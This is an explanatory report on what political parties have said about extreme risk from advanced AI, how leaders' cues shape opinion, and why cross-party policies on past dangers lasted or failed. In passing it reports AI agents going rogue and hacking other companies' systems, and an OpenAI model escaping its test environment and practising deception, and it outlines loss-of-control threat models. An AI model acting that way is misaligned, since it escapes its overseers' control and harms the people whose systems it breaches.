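# Political parties and extreme risk from advanced AI: what they have said, and what would make cross-party agreement last

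## What counts as a party's position on extreme AI risk

Extreme risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes mass deaths, the lasting loss of human control over events, or human extinction. Some party leaders have said in public that this danger is real and requires action. Others have dismissed it, and many have never mentioned it. What they say matters because rival parties take turns in government, and each can keep, weaken or scrap its predecessor's policies.

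The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that may follow them. The most advanced of these would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump ordered the federal government on 29 September 2026 to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A federal paper on "Super Intelligence" from after that date may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a government website.

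On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the best-known short text on extreme AI risk. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign. The only politician on the centre's list of notable signatories is Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

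People who warn of catastrophe don't always mean extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. It reserves "existential" for threats to humanity's whole long-term potential. "Extreme risk" covers both, so only a politician's exact words can show which one was meant.

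### Misuse and loss of control

The two main routes to such an outcome are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person does the harm with help from AI. The usual example is a model that guides someone through making a biological weapon. In loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Either route could in principle lead to extinction.

A party can accept that misuse is a real risk and reject loss of control without contradicting itself. Misuse has a human culprit, against whom governments can already use police, export controls and weapons laws. If the risk is loss of control, the fault lies in the product, which suggests restricting the companies that build it. A party keen on growth or on beating China will find those restrictions harder to accept.

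The evidence for misuse and for loss of control also differs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. On loss of control, it found experts divided, with some calling it implausible and others considering even extinction plausible. According to the report, loss of control would require an AI system that has the abilities to undermine human control, tends to use them that way, and works somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A sceptic can dispute the risk by doubting any one of these conditions.

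Bengio and colleagues also judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities, but their evidence predates December 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such break-ins alone do not meet the definition, which requires that people can no longer correct or stop the system, but they make the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction.

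*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the case for loss of control scenarios as "weak plausibility". It advises policymakers to treat that finding as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk, and to analyse loss of control separately from misuse because the danger arises inside the system itself. Rival parties could cite the finding in support of opposing positions, depending on whether they stress "weak" or "plausibility".

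Official texts can cover risks that parties have not raised with voters. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. That does not show that any party in the European Parliament has campaigned on the risk.

### Where to find a party's position

A party's position is what it has committed itself to through its platform, leader, official spokespeople or votes. Remarks by other members count only if the party adopts them.

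The first place to look for a party's position is the document it publishes before an election, called a manifesto in Britain and a platform in the United States. This document carries the party's full authority, but it becomes outdated quickly. Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, compared the manifestos for that year's British general election and found AI pledges in nearly all of them. Two parties emphasised regulation, two the public interest and one innovation, while another didn't mention AI. But a pledge about AI in hospitals doesn't show where a party stands on extreme risk, and a manifesto from mid-2024 predates much of the evidence that a party would now have to address.

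Leaders' speeches are more up to date than party platforms. Leaders' statements are also party cues, signals of where the party stands that supporters and opponents use to form their own views. In Westminster systems, such as those of Britain, Canada and Australia, the front bench also speaks for the party. It consists of ministers and the official opposition's spokespeople, and all other members are backbenchers. American parties are more loosely organized. The president in practice speaks for the president's party, but the other party usually has no single leader, only leaders in the House and the Senate, so its position can be hard to determine.

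Votes leave a firmer record. Britain's Parliament publishes how each member voted in every division, or formal vote, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Additional Material*. Parties mark the votes that matter most to them with a "three-line whip", a strict instruction to attend and vote with the party. Members who defy it risk their chances of promotion, and the party can expel them from its parliamentary group, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. A whipped vote therefore shows what the leadership wanted, while a free vote, on which the party gives no instruction, is evidence only about the members. Congress also records votes by name, but American leaders have weaker means of discipline, so a vote there reveals a party position only when nearly all of a party's members vote the same way. Even then, it may not reveal their position on AI, because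 an AI clause may be part of a budget bill that lawmakers reject over taxes.

These sources can differ because different people write them for different audiences at different times. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2022), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, compared three ways of placing parties on the left–right scale and on European integration, and found that they gave different results. Changes in position are even harder to measure. Adams, Bernardi and colleagues (2019), in *A problem with empirical studies of party policy shifts*, found that the usual measures of whether a party has shifted do not correlate with one another. Neither study is about AI, but parties have said far less about AI than about left–right issues, so there is even less reason to trust any one source alone. It is sensible to report each piece of evidence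 with its date, and to give a recent whipped vote or leader's pledge more weight than an old manifesto.

### A scale for what parties have said

How a party describes AI is better evidence of its position than how often it mentions AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 countries' parliaments, found that party families differed only modestly in how much attention they gave the topic. They differed more in how they described it. Of the radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten presented AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right overwhelmingly talked about opportunity, productivity and modernisation. Jobs are not extreme risk, but two parties can similarly mention "AI safety" equally often and mean quite different things.

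The five steps below are a home-made device for comparing parties, not a measure that political scientists use.

1. Silence: the party has said nothing that bears on AI as a danger.
2. General talk of "safety": the party wants AI to be safe, responsible or trustworthy, but names no way in which it could cause a catastrophe.
3. Acknowledgement of catastrophic misuse: the party accepts that people could use AI to kill on a large scale.
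4. Acknowledgement of loss of control or extinction: the party accepts that people could lose control of AI systems for good, or that AI could end the human species.
5. Commitment to a binding rule: the party has promised or voted for a law that obliges AI developers to do something, or to stop doing something, because of one of those dangers.

Acknowledgement means a public statement by the party or its leader that the risk is real enough to require action. Saying only that some experts are worried does not count.

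Denial is a category separate from the scale. It is an explicit statement that the danger is not real or deserves no action. Denial makes it harder than silence does for a party to take up the subject later, because the party must first retract its statement. Denial can also be partial. A party may accept that misuse is a risk but ridicule the idea of losing control of AI, in which case the record should include both positions.

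Three invented sentences show how the sorting works. "We will make sure that AI is safe and works for every family" is general talk of safety, at step 2, whoever says it. "Killer robots belong in the cinema, but terrorists with chatbots are a real threat and we must stop them" reaches step 3 if a party leader says it, though it also denies the risk of loss of control. "We could lose control of these machines for good, so we will make it illegal to train the largest ones without a licence" is a step 5 commitment if a leader says it, but doesn't change the party's position if a backbencher does.

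The top steps of the scale do not always build on each other. A party could reach step 5 by promising a strict law against AI help with biological weapons, without ever accepting that anyone might lose control of an AI system. Each commitment therefore needs a note of the danger it addresses. By contrast, a leader who endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement would be at step 4, having named extinction but promised no law.

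### Who can undo what

Promises become policy in several legal forms, and the people who can undo each form are not the same.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but any later president can amend or revoke it alone, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that such policies may be less likely to persist from one administration to the next. It gives the example of an April 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*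 is also defunct, according to AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies. Executive orders also cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has granted.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. A US president cannot repeal one alone, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. Congress has to pass another law. Statutes are easier to undo in Britain, where a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually get an old act repealed. American federal statutes can also cancel or block state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can thus undo a state's AI law without any vote in that state.

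Voluntary agreements depend on the goodwill of their signatories. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump on outside evaluators, independent board oversight and other controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but Basu reported that its only link to legislation is a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The companies have since accepted deadlines of 31 December for outside auditors and January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but missing one would still not break the law, and a signatory or a later president could drop the arrangement without asking a legislature.

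A private member's bill on AI is good evidence of its sponsor's views but weak evidence of the party's position, unless ministers or the opposition front bench adopt it. In Westminster systems, these are bills introduced by members of parliament who are not ministers. One that passes is a statute like any other, and only another act can repeal it. Abortion became legal in Great Britain this way in 1967. Most fail, because the government controls nearly all of Parliament's time. Opponents can also talk a bill out, and if it needs new public spending, ministers can stop it by declining to move the necessary motion. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law, and only five of those began in the House of Lords. Members often introduce them to put pressure on the government rather than to change the law directly.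 Ministers sometimes draft such a bill themselves and give it to a backbencher to introduce, in which case it has government support from the start.

### Durability and consensus

Policy durability is how far a policy keeps its legal force, funding and purpose after the government that made it leaves office. A policy can keep some of these and lose others. For example, a state institute for testing AI models could keep its statute and budget while new ministers gave it other work. Legal force also does not guarantee results, even under the government that acted. In his first week as president, Obama signed an order presented as the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, but the Congressional Research Service found that the facility was still open in July 2024.

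How long a policy lasts therefore depends only partly on its legal form. Cross-party consensus matters because much of the rest depends on whether the next government wants to keep the policy. Such consensus means that the leaderships of rival parties agree on a danger and on at least one measure against it. In countries with two main parties, such as the United States, it is usually called "bipartisan".

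Journalists and campaigners also call a bill "bipartisan" when it has one sponsor from each side, but sponsorship commits only the sponsors. Two senators from rival parties can sponsor a bill on loss of control while both leaderships ignore it or work against it. Such a bill may be the start of a consensus, which forms when the leaderships back the bill, either in a statement or in how they tell their members to vote. Whether the bill then has enough votes to pass is a separate matter.

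Under the definition, parties must agree on both the danger and the measure, and they can easily agree on only one. Two leaders might both say that AI could escape human control, but one might want licences for developers while the other wants to leave the problem to the companies. Or one party might support limits on AI chip exports because it fears uncontrollable systems, while its rival supports them to hold back China. Those limits could survive several elections, but they would be at risk as soon as relations with China improved.

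## How party leaders' statements influence voters and lawmakers

Rival parties can agree on a danger only if their leaders commit themselves publicly. But a leader's statements can turn the other party against a policy it might have accepted.

A party leader's statement can help a policy last through four steps. Suppose a prime minister says AI could escape human control and that developers must let the state test their largest models. First, many of her supporters adopt her view. Second, her party's legislators and officials learn that they can back testing without harming their careers. Third, companies hire staff to prepare for the tests, and an agency trains inspectors. Fourth, if her party later wants to drop the tests, its leaders have to explain why the danger they once described no longer matters. Researchers have studied the first step far more closely than the others.

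### Do supporters follow their leaders?

In the classic account, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people have no settled opinion on most policies. They pick up messages from politicians and the news, reject those they can tell clash with their outlook, and answer pollsters based on whatever is on their mind at the time. People who follow politics closely receive more of these messages and are better at recognizing which side each one comes from. Early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both American parties backed it, well-informed liberals and conservatives both supported it more than people who paid little attention to politics. By 1970 the leaders had split, and the best-informed liberals and conservatives had moved apart. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, attentive voters will be the first to follow their party's leaders, whether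 the parties agree or split.

Zaller relied mostly on surveys, which can't easily show whether voters are following politicians or politicians are following the polls. To separate the two, Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. People who disagree with their candidate on a newly prominent issue should move away from the candidate if they choose politicians for their policies, or change their minds about the issue if they follow politicians. In the American election of 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Lenz found little sign that people switched candidates over it. Once they learned where the candidates stood, they tended to adopt the view of the one they already preferred. Voters did punish leaders for bad results, such as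 a weak economy. If the same holds for AI, a leader risks few votes by warning about it, and more by being in office when something goes badly wrong.

Even a panel can't rule out that some other event changed people's minds between interviews, but experiments can, because they assign the cue at random. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) made use of Donald Trump's having supported both liberal and conservative policies at various times. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, some respondents read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 and then gave their own opinion, while a control group answered without hearing his position. Other questions covered guns, abortion, immigration, health care and climate change. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most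 likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, notes a weaker effect among Democrats who saw a cue from Barack Obama.

The finding about people with little political knowledge seems to contradict Zaller's view that attentive people respond most clearly to leaders. The two probably differ because everyone in an experiment's treatment group hears the cue, whereas in ordinary life someone who ignores politics may never learn that a party leader has said anything about AI. Unless the leader keeps repeating the message, a speech is therefore likely to move fewer people than a survey experiment suggests.

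A party's influence on its voters also depends on who speaks for it. In October 2025, a POLITICO poll of 2,051 American adults asked people to weigh changes in their taxes against who supported a measure. Trump voters would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a measure that Trump endorsed, but only $27 for one that other Republican lawmakers endorsed, according to WJBC, an Illinois radio station. The exact sums mean little, since nobody had to pay, but the gap between them suggests that a warning about AI from a group of Republican senators would sway Trump voters much less than one from a Republican president.

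### Lawmakers, companies and the cost of reversal

Legislators have more to lose than voters do from disagreeing with their party leader. In Westminster systems, the leader decides who joins the front bench. In the United States, a president can endorse a challenger in a party primary, the contest that chooses the party's candidate. A legislator who is worried about AI may therefore stay quiet until the leader has spoken. A clear statement from the leader also helps officials. For example, an agency head who wants money for model testing can quote it in the budget request.

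A leader's statement can also harden the opposition. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Frances Lee examined more than 8,000 US Senate votes between 1981 and 2004. Many concerned matters with no obvious left or right side, such as space exploration. About a third of these votes split along party lines when the president had taken no position, compared with more than half when the president had taken one. Lee argues that this happens because the parties are competing for power as well as disagreeing about policy. A success for the president helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to resist even a proposal that it doesn't mind.

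Presidents may choose to take up issues that are already becoming contentious, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, Lee's finding seems to apply to AI. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators in the early years of AI policy, found broad support in both parties, even for some forms of regulation, when neither party had sent clear cues. Lee's result is harder to apply to Britain or Canada, where parties whip most votes whether or not the prime minister has spoken on the issue.

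The third step, in which companies and agencies plan around a policy, depends more on money than on opinion. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted, largely because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, and later Congresses added new ones. Like the airlines, an AI company that has paid for auditors and testing teams might come to prefer a rule that binds its competitors too. But companies will spend that money only if they expect the rule to last, and a leader who often changes position gives them little reason to expect that.

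The last step, in which leaders keep their position because reversing it would be embarrassing, is the weakest. Barber and Pope found that many Republicans would follow Trump in either direction, so a leader who drops a warning about AI can expect many supporters to drop it as well. Journalists and opponents will quote the old speech, but the leader may not need their votes. The speech also commits only the party whose leader gave it. A new leader from another party has nothing to retract unless they also acknowledged the danger, perhaps while in opposition. The opposition leader's statements can therefore matter more than the prime minister's to whether a policy survives a change of government.

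### When an endorsement drives the other party away

Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) tested how a party leader's endorsement of a policy affects supporters of both parties. In survey experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign, Nicholson told some respondents that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy. The endorsement did not persuade the candidate's own side, but it turned supporters of the other party against the policy. A similar experiment with President George W. Bush also turned Democrats against the policy without persuading Republicans. Naming a party without a politician did not have this polarising effect.

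Nicholson found no clear effect on a leader's own supporters, which appears to conflict with Barber and Pope's finding. The difference may be due to the leaders studied. Bush was very unpopular by 2008 and McCain was never especially well loved among Republicans, whereas Trump's supporters are unusually attached to him. If so, how much support a leader's endorsement adds to an AI policy depends on the leader's own standing, but an endorsement by any leader is likely to lose the policy some support in the other party.

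In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with opinion polls, and also ran an experiment. They found that messages from Democratic politicians were common in the coverage, and that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to them. The usual explanation is that Republican voters learned their scepticism from Republican politicians and conservative organisations. On Merkley and Stecula's account, a party can damage a cause by championing it loudly and alone, even when the evidence for it is good. The comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but the experiment's results point the same way.

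Trade agreements may be a closer comparison for AI rules, since both are long, technical and hard for an ordinary voter to judge. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments that varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical American free trade deal. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. Encouraging cues, such as support from their own party, had little effect. The same discouraging cues had no significant effect on views of tax or youth employment policy. Ma and Miles conclude that discouraging cues from politicians about a trade deal make people anxious about who will lose from it. AI provokes at least as much of that anxiety, but nobody seems to have tested whether these cues affect support for AI rules in the same way.

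Andreas Dür and Bernd Schlipphak ran an experiment in Germany and Spain on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Hearing the position of a party they distrusted made respondents less supportive of the agreement, whether that party was for it or against it. So in a multiparty system, a distrusted party's opposition to an AI law would not necessarily make the law more attractive to everyone else.

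The POLITICO poll of October 2025 measured backlash among Americans who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. They would accept a $61 monthly tax rise for a measure that Democrats supported, but would back one that Trump supported only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. A later POLITICO poll, described in Political Wire's *Trump's Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026), found that endorsements from many leading politicians and interest groups could lose a candidate in a close race more support than they gained.

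A backlash may already be under way in attitudes to AI companies. Democrats and Republicans rated these companies about equally in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats viewed them less favourably and Republicans more favourably, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Between those dates, a Republican president had taken up AI as a national project. The shift fits Nicholson's result, but Democrats could also have turned against the companies over jobs or data centres.

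In all these studies, the damage comes from a leader who speaks for one side. Zaller's Vietnam example suggests that a joint statement would work differently, because voters who reject the other party's leader would hear the same message from their own. A joint statement is difficult in practice because one leader usually has to speak first.

### Arguments still persuade people whose leader disagrees

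Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether party loyalty makes people less receptive to the other side's arguments. Respondents read short messages containing arguments and evidence, drawn from a set of 48 covering 24 policy issues. Some also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position to the message. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message was just as persuasive to people who knew that their leader disagreed with it.

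A party leader can sway voters more than a good argument does without making the argument less persuasive. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 in every 100 of a party's voters favour compulsory testing of AI models, and that their leader's opposition lowers this to 40. A good argument for testing would have won over four people if the leader had said nothing. It still wins over about four, so support ends up at 44, six below where it started.

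So the study is consistent with Barber and Pope, who showed that many partisans move towards their leader's position but not that they stop listening to anyone else. It also doesn't show that good arguments can outweigh a determined leader's influence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the result. But in the original survey, each respondent read the argument, and the leader's position came without the supporting reasons that friendly media would normally add. In ordinary life, a voter may hear the leader every week and never come across the argument.

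Attacks on the messenger may have a different effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning made the chatbot 28 per cent less persuasive to them, and they argued back more. If people respond to human experts in the same way, which the experiment didn't test, a party leader who calls AI safety researchers partisan would harm their case more than one who merely disagrees with them.

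### Experiments on AI policy

The study closest to the subject of extreme risk used focus groups, not a controlled experiment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about the dangers of AI. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Both groups took the future dangers more seriously in response to this script.

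The second script also differed in other ways. For instance, it included an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it omitted a weak argument from the first script about AI making people stupid. The groups were also small, and none of the three executives speaks for a party. The sessions therefore don't prove that events, rather than famous names, persuade conservatives. They do suggest that a warning from the industry won't automatically persuade voters on the right, and that a politician who repeats it may need to point to something that has happened.

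In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by five prominent people, without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with a passage by Pope Leo XIV asking the builders of AI to cultivate moral judgement, and 44 per cent agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against working people. Fewer agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress (38 per cent), a call by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, to cut red tape (35 per cent), and the investor Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation (32 per cent). These figures measure the appeal of the words alone. A test of party cues would need to measure, for example, how Democrats react when told that the claim about working people came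 from Hawley.

The same survey included a randomized experiment on how a candidate's stance on AI affects support for that candidate, rather than how parties influence voters' views on AI. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican congressional candidate with one randomly chosen stance on AI, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support by favoring making AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws lost support in the states where Trump is strongest, including among Republican voters. In Democratic states, Republican voters preferred such candidates. Toscano and Stone advise treating the answers with caution, and Lenz's panels give another reason to do so, since people who say an issue would change their vote usually keep their candidate. Toscano and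 Stone's institute has also campaigned against blocking state AI laws.

In the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political speech about AI, automation and jobs, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In a control group that read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Reading an optimistic or balanced speech also made people about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition on the subject.

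The statements brought people's views of AI closer together, because those who started out positive moved more after reading the pessimistic statement and those who started out negative moved more after reading the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues see this as a reason for parties to avoid talking about AI, since doing so neither mobilises supporters nor divides the electorate in a way that helps them. The result may also mean that political talk about AI isn't divisive until it is linked to a party, but the experiment couldn't test this because it didn't attribute the statements to any party.

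Other studies have varied the source of a message about AI, but the sources were not parties. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that 2,142 Americans responded almost the same way whether a scientist or a journalist described AI's effect on the environment. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied both the content and the source of messages, but the messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for rules written by governments with support for rules written by private firms. A survey in Germany and the United States, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), found that supporters of the Greens and the Democrats favored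 moderating what AI systems produce more than others did, much as their parties' politicians do. This correlation does not show that the voters were following the politicians, because the politicians could have been following their voters.

We know of no experiment that varies which party a warning about extreme AI risk comes from. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show several groups the same sentence about losing control of AI, attributed to the president, to the leading figure of the other party, to both together, or to nobody, and then ask each group about a specific law. The group that saw both names would be the most informative, because cross-party consensus depends on leaders of both parties giving the same warning.

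The test would be worth running soon, while Democratic and Republican voters still mostly agree. In a June 2026 poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 87 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans agreed that Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI. Once a party leader becomes closely identified with the issue, researchers will find it much harder to recruit people who haven't already heard that leader's position.

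## How cross-party agreements on earlier dangers lasted or failed, 1988 to 2025

It takes years to learn whether a policy outlives the government that made it. AI laws are still too new to show much, so the better evidence comes from older laws on other subjects.

### Research on why laws survive

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik concludes from cases like airline deregulation that reforms last if they break up the old circle of interests around a policy and create new groups that depend on the change. Support from both parties does little to protect reforms that don't do this. Congress cut farm subsidies in 1996 with bipartisan approval, but crop prices fell and large subsidies were back by 2002, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book. The 1986 tax reform also eroded, but more slowly, and by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code.

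Of Patashnik's cases, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 collapsed the fastest. It gave elderly Americans better medical cover and charged them for it. The House passed the final version by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, and Ronald Reagan signed it. Better-off pensioners, many of whom already had such cover, protested against paying for it again. Congress repealed the law after 16 months, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*.

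Case studies like these can explain how a law failed but not how often laws fail. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they were created. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik summarised the study's estimate that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, that adds up to a chance of between a third and two-fifths.

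Repealing a law outright is harder. In *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead studied when Congress repeals its own laws, using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last. An article for the LSE (2015) applies the method to repeals between 1877 and 2012 and finds that repeal is more likely once voters have removed the coalition that passed the law. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* adds that most of the risk of repeal falls within ten years of enactment. One party's control of the presidency and both chambers predicts repeal only weakly. A stronger predictor is a united majority that has just returned from a long time out of power, as the Republicans had in 1995. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so a good record may not protect a law from a hostile majority.

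*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined which significant American laws later Congresses amended, and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, which suggests that a law with support in both parties should last longer because an election removes less of the coalition behind it. But a unified coalition can write the law it wants and build in protections. Maltzman's later project report, available through the grants database Grantome, likewise found that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government, when no one party controls the presidency and both chambers.

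Divided government isn't the same as cross-party consensus, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A party that controls the whole government can still pass a law with the opposition's votes, and two parties that share power may pass a grudging compromise that both want to change. Maltzman and Shipan also counted amendments that strengthened a law, so a safety rule that both parties kept tightening would look unstable by their measure.

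How a law is made may also affect how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation on provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, found that the most durable provisions had gone through long deliberation, usually in several committees, and had not come to a vote in the last moments of a session.

### American climate policy

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Two months later George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president, Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Both parties had acknowledged the danger, but the convention set no binding limit on American emissions, so their agreement required little action.

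When a binding limit came up, the parties agreed again, this time to oppose it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted developing countries, but never asked the Senate to approve it.

Republican leaders kept proposing limits on emissions for another decade. George W. Bush promised in the 2000 campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, then dropped the promise within two months of taking office. Senator John McCain sponsored a bill with the Democrat Joe Lieberman to cap emissions, which the Senate rejected by 55 votes to 43 in 2003. As the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, McCain proposed a cap that would cut emissions to 60 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050,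 while Barack Obama wanted a cut of 80 per cent. The two candidates therefore agreed on the danger and the kind of law they wanted, but differed on the size of the cut. McCain went further than his party, whose platform that year accepted that human activity had added carbon to the atmosphere but did not endorse the cap.

The agreement broke down soon after the election. In June 2009 the House passed a Democratic cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and wanted a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, had made a television advertisement about climate change with the Democratic Speaker Nancy Pelosi in 2008. By 2011 he was calling the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. The Republican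 platform of 2012 criticised Obama for treating climate change as a severe threat.

Several possible causes fit the timing. Merkley and Stecula found that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democratic politicians. There was also a recession, and fossil fuel companies and conservative groups campaigned against the bill. Whatever the mix of causes, McCain's acknowledgement did not bind anyone who came after him, because it had never become law and no company had built anything that depended on it.

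Presidents then made climate policy largely on their own authority, and their successors undid it. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. In 2022, Democrats passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. Its subsidies went to many Republican districts, and Ragusa notes that 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely". Ragusa expected the law to have a good chance of surviving, for much the same reasons that Patashnik's theory would give. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the credits anyway. The credits were less than three years old, and the companies that relied on them had had little time to become powerful.

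### The Nunn–Lugar programme

As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Americans in both parties feared that its nuclear weapons might be stolen or sold. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, first supported a plan to spend a billion dollars of the defence budget on aid. It failed that autumn, when many members of Congress worried about seeming to favour foreigners during a recession. Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with long experience of foreign policy, then presented a smaller plan to colleagues as a way to destroy weapons that could hit the United States. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and George H. W. Bush signed it in December 1991.

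The programme's legal basis was weak. The law allowed the Pentagon to use up to $400 million of existing money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Later spending depended on Congress each year, so any Congress could have ended the programme by not funding it. The president also had to certify that the countries receiving help met certain conditions.

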